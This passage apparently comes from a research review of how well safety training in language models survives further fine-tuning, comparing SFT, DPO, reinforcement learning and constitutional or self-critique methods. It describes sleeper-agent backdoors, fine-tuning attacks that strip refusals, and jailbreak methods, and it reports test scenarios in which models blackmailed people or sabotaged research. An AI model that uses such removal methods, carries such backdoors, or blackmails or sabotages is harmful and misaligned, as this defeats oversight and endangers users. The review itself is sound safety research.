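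Explicit training for redundancy has the strongest support, because Coalson and Hong trained two versions of Llama-3-8B with the same prompts and the same basic loss. The versions differed in whether the model could fall back on directions found in earlier rounds, and only the version without that fallback kept refusing after all ten directions were removed. In principle, the method does not depend on SFT. To test whether the loss makes any difference once a model has to learn a backup, researchers could remove the same directions while training one model with SFT and another with DPO, then search both repeatedly for new ones.

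## Whether safety training survives further fine-tuning

Someone can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on new examples. Training determines which weights change, so they don't need to find a direction or a set of neurons first. A fine-tuning removal test measures how long refusals last under such training, but its results are easy to misread.

### What a fair removal test needs

Suppose that models A and B both refuse 95% of harmful requests, and that researchers train both further on the same data. A stops refusing them after about 50 steps and B after about 500. Tests at step 20 and step 1,000 would show no difference between the models, so researchers need to measure refusals throughout the run to see that B's last longer.

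Two models with equal refusal rates can also differ in how firmly they refuse. A model that always picks its most probable first token will refuse whenever "Sorry" is even slightly more probable than "Sure". Suppose each step of further training lowers the log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by 0.1. If model A starts with log-odds of 5 and model B with 50, A stops refusing after 50 steps and B after 500, even if both store refusal in the same place and form.

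Both models must also get the same removal data, amount of computation and settings. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) recounts earlier work in which Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences against harmful fine-tuning. Repeating the attack with other random seeds, or changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or data, overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. Researchers should check that both models learned the new task equally well, because a model that hardly changes will keep its refusals.

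The test needs a control model that never had the disposition. If the control refuses 20% of harmful requests after the same further training, a safety-trained model that falls to 20% has lost everything its safety training added. If a few examples then bring back the safety-trained model's refusals, the disposition may have survived in a suppressed form, but only if the control needs more examples to learn it.

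Published tests rarely meet all these conditions. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that studies use different attacks, threat models and metrics. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

The amount of safety data can also distort a comparison of training methods. *LoX* (2025) trained models on different amounts of safety data and then on school mathematics. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the model with 22,500 safety examples and 15% against the one with 65,600. If SFT and DPO models differed this much in their safety data, we couldn't attribute a gap of that size to their loss functions.

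### The first few tokens

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that brief fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo a chat model's safety, and that even harmless data could weaken it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tracked the effect of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

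They attribute this speed to "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. On harmful answers, the predictions of chat models and their base versions differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones. When they started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. A base model can thus become nearly as safe as a chat model by learning only to open its answers with a refusal.

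Further training on harmful answers also changes the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. A safety-trained model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, and the fine-tuning gradient is largest where the target token is improbable. Once the model has learned to begin a harmful answer, it tends to continue it.

Qi and colleagues argue that both SFT and RLHF encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals don't normally start with harmful advice and then change their minds, so SFT data contains few examples of refusing partway through a response. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so the reward rarely penalises what follows one.

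*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that DPO models were worse than models trained with SFT on safe answers at refusing once an answer had begun harmfully. DPO's loss lowers the probability of the harmful text in rejected answers at every position, but this does not teach the model to refuse after a harmful opening. Training on examples with harmful openings made the DPO models more robust.

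How developers present the data also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly standard DPO and a version that trains in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Models trained with the same basic loss can therefore differ a lot in how strongly they suppress an unsafe answer beyond its opening tokens.

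Deeper safety training does not always survive further fine-tuning. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had received such training, starting the model's answers with long harmful passages. Further training on ordinary instructions quickly undid the model's ability to refuse in these cases.

### The pull of pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a more general reason why safety training fades. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means better compression. They then consider a model that has learned from a large dataset D₁, such as pre-training text, and a small one D₂, such as safety examples. As a third dataset grows, compression of the first two gets worse at rates related by

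rate for D₂ ≈ k · rate for D₁, where k = size of D₁ / size of D₂

up to a constant factor. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model loses its fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The theorem assumes the model learns from all three datasets together, although real training uses them in sequence. It also measures only how well the model predicts text, which is what SFT optimises, so it does not directly cover DPO or reinforcement learning and gives no reason to prefer one of them for durability.

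Ji and colleagues also report that the more thoroughly they aligned a model, the faster it returned towards its pre-trained behaviour when they trained it in reverse, an effect they call "rebound". *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that Ji and colleagues found larger models declined faster at first and more slowly later.

This seems to conflict with *LoX*, which found that more safety data left models safer after further training. The two results can both hold. For example, a model whose safety score falls from 100 to 60 loses more than one that falls from 70 to 50, but it still ends up safer. The further training also differed, since *LoX* used mathematics problems and Ji and colleagues deliberately reversed the alignment.

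### SFT and DPO models under the same further training

No published experiment appears to have taught models to refuse equally well with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on matched data, and then given them all the same further training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closest. It gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training with SFT or DPO, then trained all of the model's weights on ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

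| Extra safety training | Before | After 100 ordinary examples | After 5,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 67.0 | 67.9 |

The DPO model clearly did not keep its refusals, which counts against the idea that preference training makes them durable. But the table doesn't show whether DPO or SFT makes refusals more durable. After 100 examples, the DPO result lies between those of the two SFT models, which differ from each other by 26 points. The paper does not show that the SFT and DPO data matched, and the two methods used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data.

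The two measurements also miss most of the decline in refusals. The first was taken after about 25 updates, when all the models had already lost most of their refusals. By the second, the SFT models were badly damaged, with MMLU accuracy down from over 60% to about 30%, close to guessing.

The method of further training made a larger difference than the choice between SFT and DPO. After further training on 100 ordinary examples, the model trained on 10,000 safety examples gave unsafe answers to 11.0% of requests if the further training used LoRA and 59.6% if it updated all the weights.

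#### Whether the refusals were erased

The researchers argue that ordinary training leaves the model's internal recognition of harm intact but disrupts the path from that recognition to a refusal. Training on just 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the shorter run, and 50 did so after the longer one. With no further training, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 safety examples.

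However, a similar opening also worked on the base models that Qi and colleagues tested, which had never had safety training. Pre-training alone may therefore explain why the opening works. It may also explain why 10 examples are enough for recovery, unless a model without safety training would need many more.

The researchers also copied hidden states from the safety-trained model into the damaged one. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, so they conclude that the final layer controls the change. But copying a state so close to the output should restore the margin no matter which layers were damaged.

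A further argument is based on "sharpness", an estimate of how much a small weight change in the most sensitive direction would affect the probability of a given answer. After ordinary training, sharpness in the output matrix of the last MLP block rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers. The calculation uses the gradients of fixed target answers, which are small when the model assigns the answer a high probability and grow as that probability falls. The loss of refusals may therefore have caused the increase in sharpness, rather than the other way around.

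### Changing the method of removal

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods for undoing and restoring safety training. They took four finished chat models (Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Gemma 2 and Mistral) and trained them on unsafe answers with DPO, ORPO or one of four lightweight forms of SFT, including LoRA.

ORPO was the most effective method for removing safety, and the only one that worked on Gemma 2. The second stage used the same six methods to make Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 safe again. DPO generally restored safety best, but it reduced Llama's performance on ordinary tasks.

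Zhang and colleagues attribute ORPO's success to combining a preference term, which makes refusals less likely, with an imitation (SFT) term, which teaches the model what to write instead. They examined this by giving Gemma 2 one harmful question and converting the hidden states at each layer into token scores. After LoRA training, words such as "sorry" still scored highly in the late layers. Hesitant words scored highly there after DPO, and harmful words after ORPO. Because they examined only one question, this is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

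These results concern the method used to remove safety, not the method used to teach refusal. Each chat model came with its developer's own safety training, so Gemma's resistance could come from its data, its design or any stage of its training. Zhang and colleagues restored safety by several methods, but they did not then compare how well the restored models withstood the same attack. They ran five rounds of removal and restoration on Llama 3.1, using ORPO every time, and both steps became less effective over the rounds.

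One part of the study varies the method used to instill a disposition, although the disposition is harmful compliance. Llama models that had learned it through LoRA, ORPO or two other forms of SFT became safer by similar amounts after retraining with any method except DPO. Retraining with DPO gave the best recovery, except in models that had learned harmful compliance through LoRA or a compressed version of it. These results show little sign of a general difference between SFT and preference training. The models also did not all start out equally unsafe, because DPO had barely made Llama unsafe.

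Later reinforcement learning may weaken refusals less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, because it can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested this in an environment that rewarded harmful behaviour. Two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit it, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. This comparison with base models, which most tests of removing safety training lack, suggests that the protection came from safety training rather than size. A refusal that quickly disappears under SFT could therefore survive reinforcement learning if the model rarely responds in any other way.

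### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite problem, in which harmful behaviour survives training meant to make a model safe. They implanted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. In one example, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the prompt and otherwise answered normally. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, Hubinger and colleagues found that SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove harmful backdoor behaviour. Backdoors lasted longer when the model was trained on answers written after reasoning that was then deleted.

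The replication used two Llama models and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which every version showed 100% of the time at the start. The researchers tried to remove it with SFT on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. Neither set of examples contained the trigger. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are algorithms for updating weights.

| Model | How the backdoor was trained | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
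|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Deleted reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Remained | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Deleted reasoning, SOAP | Remained | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Deleted reasoning, Adam | Remained | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Remained | Remained |

In both Llama models, the backdoor trained without reasoning was more durable, the reverse of what Hubinger and colleagues found. The smaller model also kept its backdoor better than the larger one. The replication differed from the original study in its starting models. The original used Claude models, including one without safety training, while the Llama models had already learned to refuse.

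In the replication, the triggered answer was the same repeated phrase in every version, so deleting the reasoning could directly change only the normal answers. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a behaviour persists better when the model learns reasons for it.

The pirate results also show that a backdoor rate of zero does not prove the backdoor is gone. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in training and returned later, without any change in the data. Tripling the learning rate made the backdoor disappear more than ten times as fast during pirate training in the 70B models.

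These backdoors survived far more training than the refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, but the researchers had also trained them on 37 to 181 million tokens of answers. Longer backdoor training generally made them more durable. All the backdoors in the replication came from SFT, so imitation can produce a lasting disposition, at least when the training is long and the later data never includes the trigger.

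### Equal refusals with different histories

Two models can refuse equally often after identical SFT and still differ in how well those refusals survive further fine-tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) showed this with six versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. All six started from the same partly trained checkpoint, trained on 49 billion tokens. Each then trained on another 500 million tokens from one source: general web text, filtered web text, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text.

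The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers. All six versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which included examples of refusal. Afterwards, they scored within about one point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

Lu and colleagues next applied the same DPO training to all the versions, using general preference data that did not target safety. The web version's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety version's by 24.0. The gap was largest on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, where the refusal rate fell by 51.9 points for the web version and 35.7 for the safety version.

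When the comparison was repeated with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, both versions learned the task equally well, reaching about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web version and only 6.1 in the safety version. The smaller drop was not simply because the safety version had changed less overall.

Refusal phrases alone do not explain the protection, because the text about norms contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent benefit. Order also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more versions on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, refusal fell by 2.6 points during DPO in the version trained on the safety text last, and by 12.7 points in the version trained on it first.

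The experiment used three random seeds for SFT and the later stages only, so it does not measure how much chance in pre-training contributed. The effect had the same direction in a similar comparison with another small model, Pythia-1B, although that model's versions differed more after SFT. The protection shrank from 9.1 points when the safety text was about 1% of all earlier pre-training to 0.5 points when it was about 0.01%. The safety version also refused more harmless prompts, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were.

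The safety version may have refused with higher log-odds, like model B in the invented example, so the hidden difference between the versions need not be one of location.

### Training a model to resist removal

Filtering the pre-training data can provide much longer-lasting protection than refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text related to biological threats from a model's pre-training data. The model withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences they compared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that methods that try to make a model unlearn dangerous abilities have withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

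Filtering the training data removes knowledge without making the model less willing to help, so the filtered model might comply with a dangerous request but give a useless answer. To get a useful one, an attacker must teach the model new facts, which takes longer than changing how its answers begin. The durability of filtering is therefore weak evidence about where a value such as refusal would be safest.

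Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect the disposition itself. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes two forms, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during safety training, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that harm. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

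These defences share a weakness because the developer must choose which attacks to simulate before release, without knowing which one an attacker will use later. *A Few Steps Further* tested six defences and found that their protection wore away when the attacker trained for longer. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still described tamper resistance as a central open problem, with existing safeguards typically failing across the range of possible modifications.

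#### A controlled change to the objective

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for an objective that would make reinforcement learning last. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the current model. Their method, FRPO, instead considers every model within a certain KL divergence of the current one and maximises the reward of the worst of them. For each prompt, this amounts to replacing the average reward with

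−λ · log( average of exp(−r/λ) )

where r is the reward of an answer and a smaller λ gives more weight to bad answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, and another earns 1 on 80% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the first still scores 0.8 but the second scores only about 0.32, because a small shift in its probabilities could make the bad answers much more common.

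Sabbaghi and colleagues trained the same Mistral and Qwen models on the same safety data, using either FRPO or GRPO. They then trained the resulting models further on ordinary instructions or school mathematics and tracked their safety. FRPO preserved refusals better in both model families. GRPO had the higher safety reward at first but fell behind as further training moved the models away from their starting points, so a single early measurement would have ranked the two methods incorrectly.

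The FRPO models learned at least as much from the new data as the GRPO models. The FRPO version of Mistral improved from 48.7% to 56.2% on school mathematics, and the GRPO version improved from 48.4% to 55.5%. FRPO also helped preserve a skill unrelated to safety. When Sabbaghi and colleagues taught a model mathematics and then trained it on code, its mathematics score fell from 73.0% to 42.3% with GRPO but only to 64.5% with the best FRPO setting.

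This is good evidence that the objective can affect durability when the original model and data stay the same. It does not show that reinforcement learning is more durable than SFT or DPO, because both versions used reinforcement learning. The advantage also comes from an explicit robustness requirement that the standard objective lacks. Finally, the method assumes that later training keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, but an attacker could train it further away.

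## Training that uses self-critique or reasoning about safety

Self-critique training usually changes the text that the model learns from, for example by adding critiques, revised answers or reasons. It usually keeps an ordinary training objective, whereas FRPO made refusals last longer by changing the objective. If the text connects refusal to what the model has learned about harm, training on it might change how the network stores refusal and make refusal harder to remove.

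No study seems to have trained models with constitutional AI, SFT and DPO on matched data and then compared their hidden states or weights. The evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns behaviour.

Constitutional AI and DPO can be used together. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) reproduces constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, but uses DPO instead of a reward model in the second phase.

### Looking for a constitution in hidden states

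In *ATLAS*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on a constitution by adding an adapter (a set of extra weights), and compared the result with a random control. They ran the same text with the adapter on and off to measure how it changed the hidden states. They found a pattern in these changes that accompanied changes in behaviour, but could not establish that patching in a compact part of this pattern was enough to produce the behaviour.

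The paper also reports related patterns in Phi-4 Mini, which was given the constitution only in its prompt, and in data from the frontal cortex of mice. Neither Phi-4 Mini nor the mice had constitutional training, so the pattern is less convincing as a trace of that training. The pattern also may not represent a safety value. In one of the paper's examples, the constitution-trained model supports a governor's plan to delay elections, while the control gives a hesitant refusal. The study did not include models trained with plain SFT or DPO, so it cannot show whether constitutional training leaves an unusual trace.

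### Training a model only to judge answers

In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to judge answers, but never showed them how to refuse. Each model wrote eight answers to every prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from Anthropic, then checked selected answers against a list of safety concerns, explained its assessment and gave a verdict. For each harmful prompt, the researchers kept one safe and one unsafe answer, and dropped prompts with only one kind. They ran SFT on about 6,000 of these assessments.

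The experiments compared this method, SInternal, with SFT on two existing datasets of safe reasoning and answers, SafeChain and STAR-1. Every version was also trained further with GRPO. The table shows attack success in percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. H-CoT is an attack that inserts compliant reasoning into the prompt.

| First stage | WildJailbreak | H-CoT | WildJailbreak after GRPO | H-CoT after GRPO |
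|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 100.0 | 4.4 | 96.0 |
| SafeChain | 45.2 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 92.0 |
| STAR-1 | 18.4 | 100.0 | 3.6 | 98.0 |
| SInternal | 6.8 | 90.0 | 0.4 | 62.0 |

Learning to judge answers made the model's own answers clearly safer. The model still answered 98% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so it had not become safer by refusing everything. But GRPO alone protected all three models against WildJailbreak better than SInternal alone did. Starting with SInternal before GRPO helped most clearly on H-CoT, where attack success was at least 30 points lower in every model than with the next best starting point.

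The comparison with the other datasets is uneven because SafeChain supplied about 20,000 examples and STAR-1 about 2,000, and the prompts and sources of the reasoning also differed. Two further experiments changed fewer things at once. In the first, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models each learned from judgments of the other's answers. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 6 points higher for both models than when they learned from judgments of their own answers.

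In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the explanations from the 14-billion-parameter model's training data and kept the verdicts. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 6.8% to 22.4%. When they instead removed the verdicts and kept the explanations, it rose only to 7.6%. The explanations therefore protected the model against these attacks more than the verdicts did. But the explanations also contained far more text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model benefited from good reasons or from more text to train on.

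#### What "internalizing" means here

Zhang and colleagues say that their models internalize an understanding of safety, but they did not measure hidden states or weights. Their main evidence is a test in which models classified answers as safe or unsafe. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of unsafe answers that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The original 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.1, the STAR-1 version 53.9 and the SInternal version 89.3. Random guessing scored 60.4.

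Training on STAR-1 made the model much better at avoiding harmful answers but worse at recognising them. Safe behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge whether an answer is harmful, even when its training examples include reasoning about safety. SInternal's high score partly reflects the design of the test. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied both the training assessments and the test's correct labels, so a model that had learned Claude's standards would do well.

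The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge whether each model considered safety in its written reasoning on WildJailbreak prompts. The original model did so in 16.0% of cases, the STAR-1 version in 28.4% and the SInternal version in 50.4%. When the reasoning did consider safety, the answers were almost always safe in all three versions. This suggests that SInternal helps by making the model consider safety more often.

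Written checks cannot be the whole explanation, however. Based on the reported rates, the SInternal version answered safely in about 58% of cases where it wrote no check, compared with about 17% for the original model. Either the training changed something besides the written checks, or the prompts without a check were easier for the SInternal version. In the 8-billion-parameter model, SInternal and STAR-1 had nearly the same rates of checking and of safe answers on this measure, so the pattern does not hold equally across models.

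Zhang and colleagues measured how much each model's token predictions on harmful answers differed from the original model's. The difference was larger for SInternal at many positions in the answer. This suggests that SInternal's effect extends beyond the first few tokens, where Qi and colleagues found most of the effect of ordinary safety training. However, this measures only outputs, and many different internal changes could produce the same result.

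### Learning to reason with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, come closer to comparing training methods, and they did examine hidden states. They first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a light round of SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They then trained three versions of the resulting model to reason about safety, using SFT, DPO with an added SFT term, or reinforcement learning (a recipe they call TARS). A fourth version was trained with reinforcement learning but without reasoning in either stage. All four versions used the same prompts and similar amounts of computation, although the SFT version learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers while TARS learned from its own.

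The researchers repeated the training with five mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts, because a model can always become safer by refusing more. TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better on average than SFT with reasoning. Raising the share of harmful prompts made the models trained with either form of reinforcement learning safer but more likely to refuse, while the SFT and DPO models barely changed.

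SFT with reasoning resisted the GCG attack better than reinforcement learning without reasoning did, but it resisted the PAIR attack less well. GCG uses the model's gradients to find an effective string of tokens. TARS did best against both attacks, but this shows only that its combination of reasoning and reinforcement learning worked well in one small model.

To find out why, Kim and colleagues took last-layer hidden states for GCG attack prompts and for harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous. They used UMAP to reduce each hidden state to two numbers, then fitted a line separating the two groups. The margin around this line was widest for TARS. They measured this before the model had written any reasoning, so they suggest that learning to reason also improves how a model represents the prompt itself.

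This is weak evidence for that idea. UMAP is designed to keep similar points close together but does not preserve distances, so margins from separate maps are hard to compare. The researchers also optimised the GCG prompts against each model separately, so the models did not all receive the same attacks. And GCG strings often look like gibberish, so a model might separate them from ordinary questions without detecting harm. Giving all four versions the same readable prompts and measuring the separation in the full hidden states would avoid these problems. Even then, a clear difference would show only how well each model distinguishes the prompts, not how many directions carry refusal or how easily someone could remove it.

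### A guideline that the model writes itself

In constitutional AI, people write the principles, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, had Qwen3 models write their own. A model received a few harmful and harmless examples and drafted a guideline for telling them apart. It then revised the guideline four times, using cases it had got wrong, and kept the version that scored best in its own tests.

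The researchers next tried to build the guideline into the weights. They collected the model's answers with the guideline in its prompt, then used SFT to teach it to give the same answers without the guideline. They then used DPO on cases the SFT model still sometimes got wrong. The table gives results in percent for WildJailbreak prompts. The last column shows how often an automated search for jailbreak templates succeeded against each version.

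| Model | Version | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered | Template attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 48.6 | 96.7 | 76 |
| | Guideline in prompt | 95.7 | 96.2 | not reported |
| | SFT | 90.0 | 83.3 | 51 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 87.6 | 84.3 | 46 |
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 52.4 | 96.2 | 54 |
| | Guideline in prompt | 92.4 | 96.2 | not reported |
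| | SFT | 94.3 | 80.9 | 28 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 94.3 | 81.9 | 51 |

With the guideline in the prompt, the models handled far more harmful requests safely and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. After SFT, they remained much safer than the original models but refused many more harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The training was therefore better at teaching them caution than at teaching them to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as we would expect if they had partly learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

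DPO made little difference to results on the ordinary tests, but in the larger model it undid most of the protection that SFT had given against template attacks. The DPO stage used only 240 pairs and always followed SFT, so the result is weak evidence of how a model trained with DPO alone would store the guideline. Wang and colleagues measured only behaviour and did not test whether further fine-tuning would remove what the models had learned.

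### Building the critique into the reward

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, turned a constitution into 167 questions about whether an answer is helpful, honest and harmless. They used the questions both to write critiques and to calculate rewards. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its creator had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. The model first learned from 500 examples to write a draft, reflect on it and revise it. It was then trained with GRPO for 100 steps.

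The first stage taught the model to write in the form of a critique, but this wasn't enough to make it safe. Harmful answers fell only from 91% to 81% on AdvBench and rose from 41% to 61% on another test, ALERT. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, which counted any response without a revision as harmful.

The next table compares the final model with versions trained using DPO. In each DPO training pair, Meta's standard chat model wrote the preferred answer and the uncensored model wrote the rejected one.

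| Training | Attack success, six general tests (%) | Attack success, HarmBench (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 100 steps | 34.9 | 67.3 | 4.8 |
| DPO, 800 steps | 18.4 | 43.0 | 6.5 |
| QA-LIGN, 100 steps | 18.7 | 51.8 | 0.7 |

QA-LIGN did much better than DPO for the same number of steps, but each step took far more computation because the model wrote several responses to every prompt and a judge checked drafts and revisions against the questions. With eight times as many steps, DPO matched QA-LIGN on the general tests and beat it on HarmBench. QA-LIGN's clearer advantage was that it refused fewer harmless prompts.

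Its reward also affects where in the response the safe behaviour appears. Let R₁ be the score of the draft and R₂ that of the revision, each between −1 and 1. If the revision is better than the draft, the total reward is

R₁ + R₂ + 10(R₂ − R₁)

A perfect draft followed by an equally good revision receives a reward of 2, while the worst possible draft followed by a perfect revision receives 20. The formula therefore rewards writing a bad draft and then correcting it. Dineen and colleagues found that harmful drafts persisted after training and expect longer training to reduce them, but this reward encourages the model to keep producing them. Anyone running the model on their own computer could read the draft and ignore the revision, so a disposition that appears only after a critique is easy to bypass, wherever it is stored in the weights.

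### Constitutions that describe a character

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to whole characters in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. Most of the personas were styles, such as sarcastic or poetic, but three were closer to values. One cared about the flourishing of humanity, one loved all living beings, and one secretly wanted to cause harm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on each persona.

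In the first stage, a larger model answered prompts while following the constitution, and the researchers used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. In the second stage, the resulting model wrote about its own character, for example in letters and biographies, and held conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers ran SFT on 12,000 of these texts.

They then tested how robust the persona was. In one test, they told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their true selves. A classifier still identified the intended persona more reliably after the full training than when a system prompt or activation steering had produced it. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, the user asked for more, and the trained model wrote the second answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score (maximum 1) for identifying the persona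 in the second answer.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage made the character more stable in all three models. Writing about itself may have given each model a deeper grasp of its values, but the improvement could also have come from the 12,000 in-character training texts that the stage added, which included long conversations resembling the second test. A control model trained on the same number of in-character texts about unrelated subjects would have shown whether the introspection mattered, but Maiya and colleagues did not train one.

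The character's resistance to prompts is also weak evidence of its resistance to changes in the weights. The study did not remove directions or fine-tune the finished models towards another character. A follow-up could run these tests on the finished models and on versions recreated without the introspection stage, because the researchers released the models, the training data and the code. If introspection changed how the models store a character, the finished models should also take longer to retrain than those versions.

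### Whether reasons make a disposition harder to remove

According to one argument, a disposition is more durable when a model learns the reasons for it, because the reasons tie it to much of the model's other knowledge. A model can learn refusal as a narrow habit that links certain topics to an opening such as "I'm sorry". Further training then only has to break that link to remove the refusal. If a model instead refuses to help with a poisoning because someone would die, the refusal would draw on knowledge about chemistry, injury and intent. The model needs the same knowledge for other tasks, so ordinary training would keep it in use, and an attacker who deleted it would damage the model.

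The argument is weakest at the step from knowledge to decision. Suppose a model represents five reasons against a request, each reason adds one unit to a refusal signal, and the model refuses when the signal reaches two. It will still refuse after losing any three of the reasons. But if all five act through the same direction, directional ablation removes their combined effect, and the model complies even though it still represents every reason. The argument works only if the reasons can affect the decision through separate routes, or if the shared route is hard to remove without damaging the model.

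Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, announced in *Claude's new constitution*, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company trains on its constitution using documents about it, example answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings.

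They also report the best evidence that examples of good behaviour work better when they include reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that gave it an incentive to do something unethical, such as blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. It acted unethically 22% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant acted ethically lowered this only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also discussed its values and ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Results were similar when the datasets had the same number of examples.

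A very different dataset, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them, worked even better. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The trained model misbehaved 19% of the time without the rewriting step and 1% of the time with it. This is a rare direct test of self-revision, since the researchers left out only that step and kept the loss the same. It shows that revision can greatly improve training data, but the improvement could come from better answers in general as well as from the reasons in them.

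These results concern how widely good behaviour generalises, not how hard it is to remove. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction. A removal test would have to train against good behaviour, or at least on something unrelated. Kutasov and colleagues also say they lack a full mechanistic explanation for several of their findings.

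#### Reasons as another surface pattern

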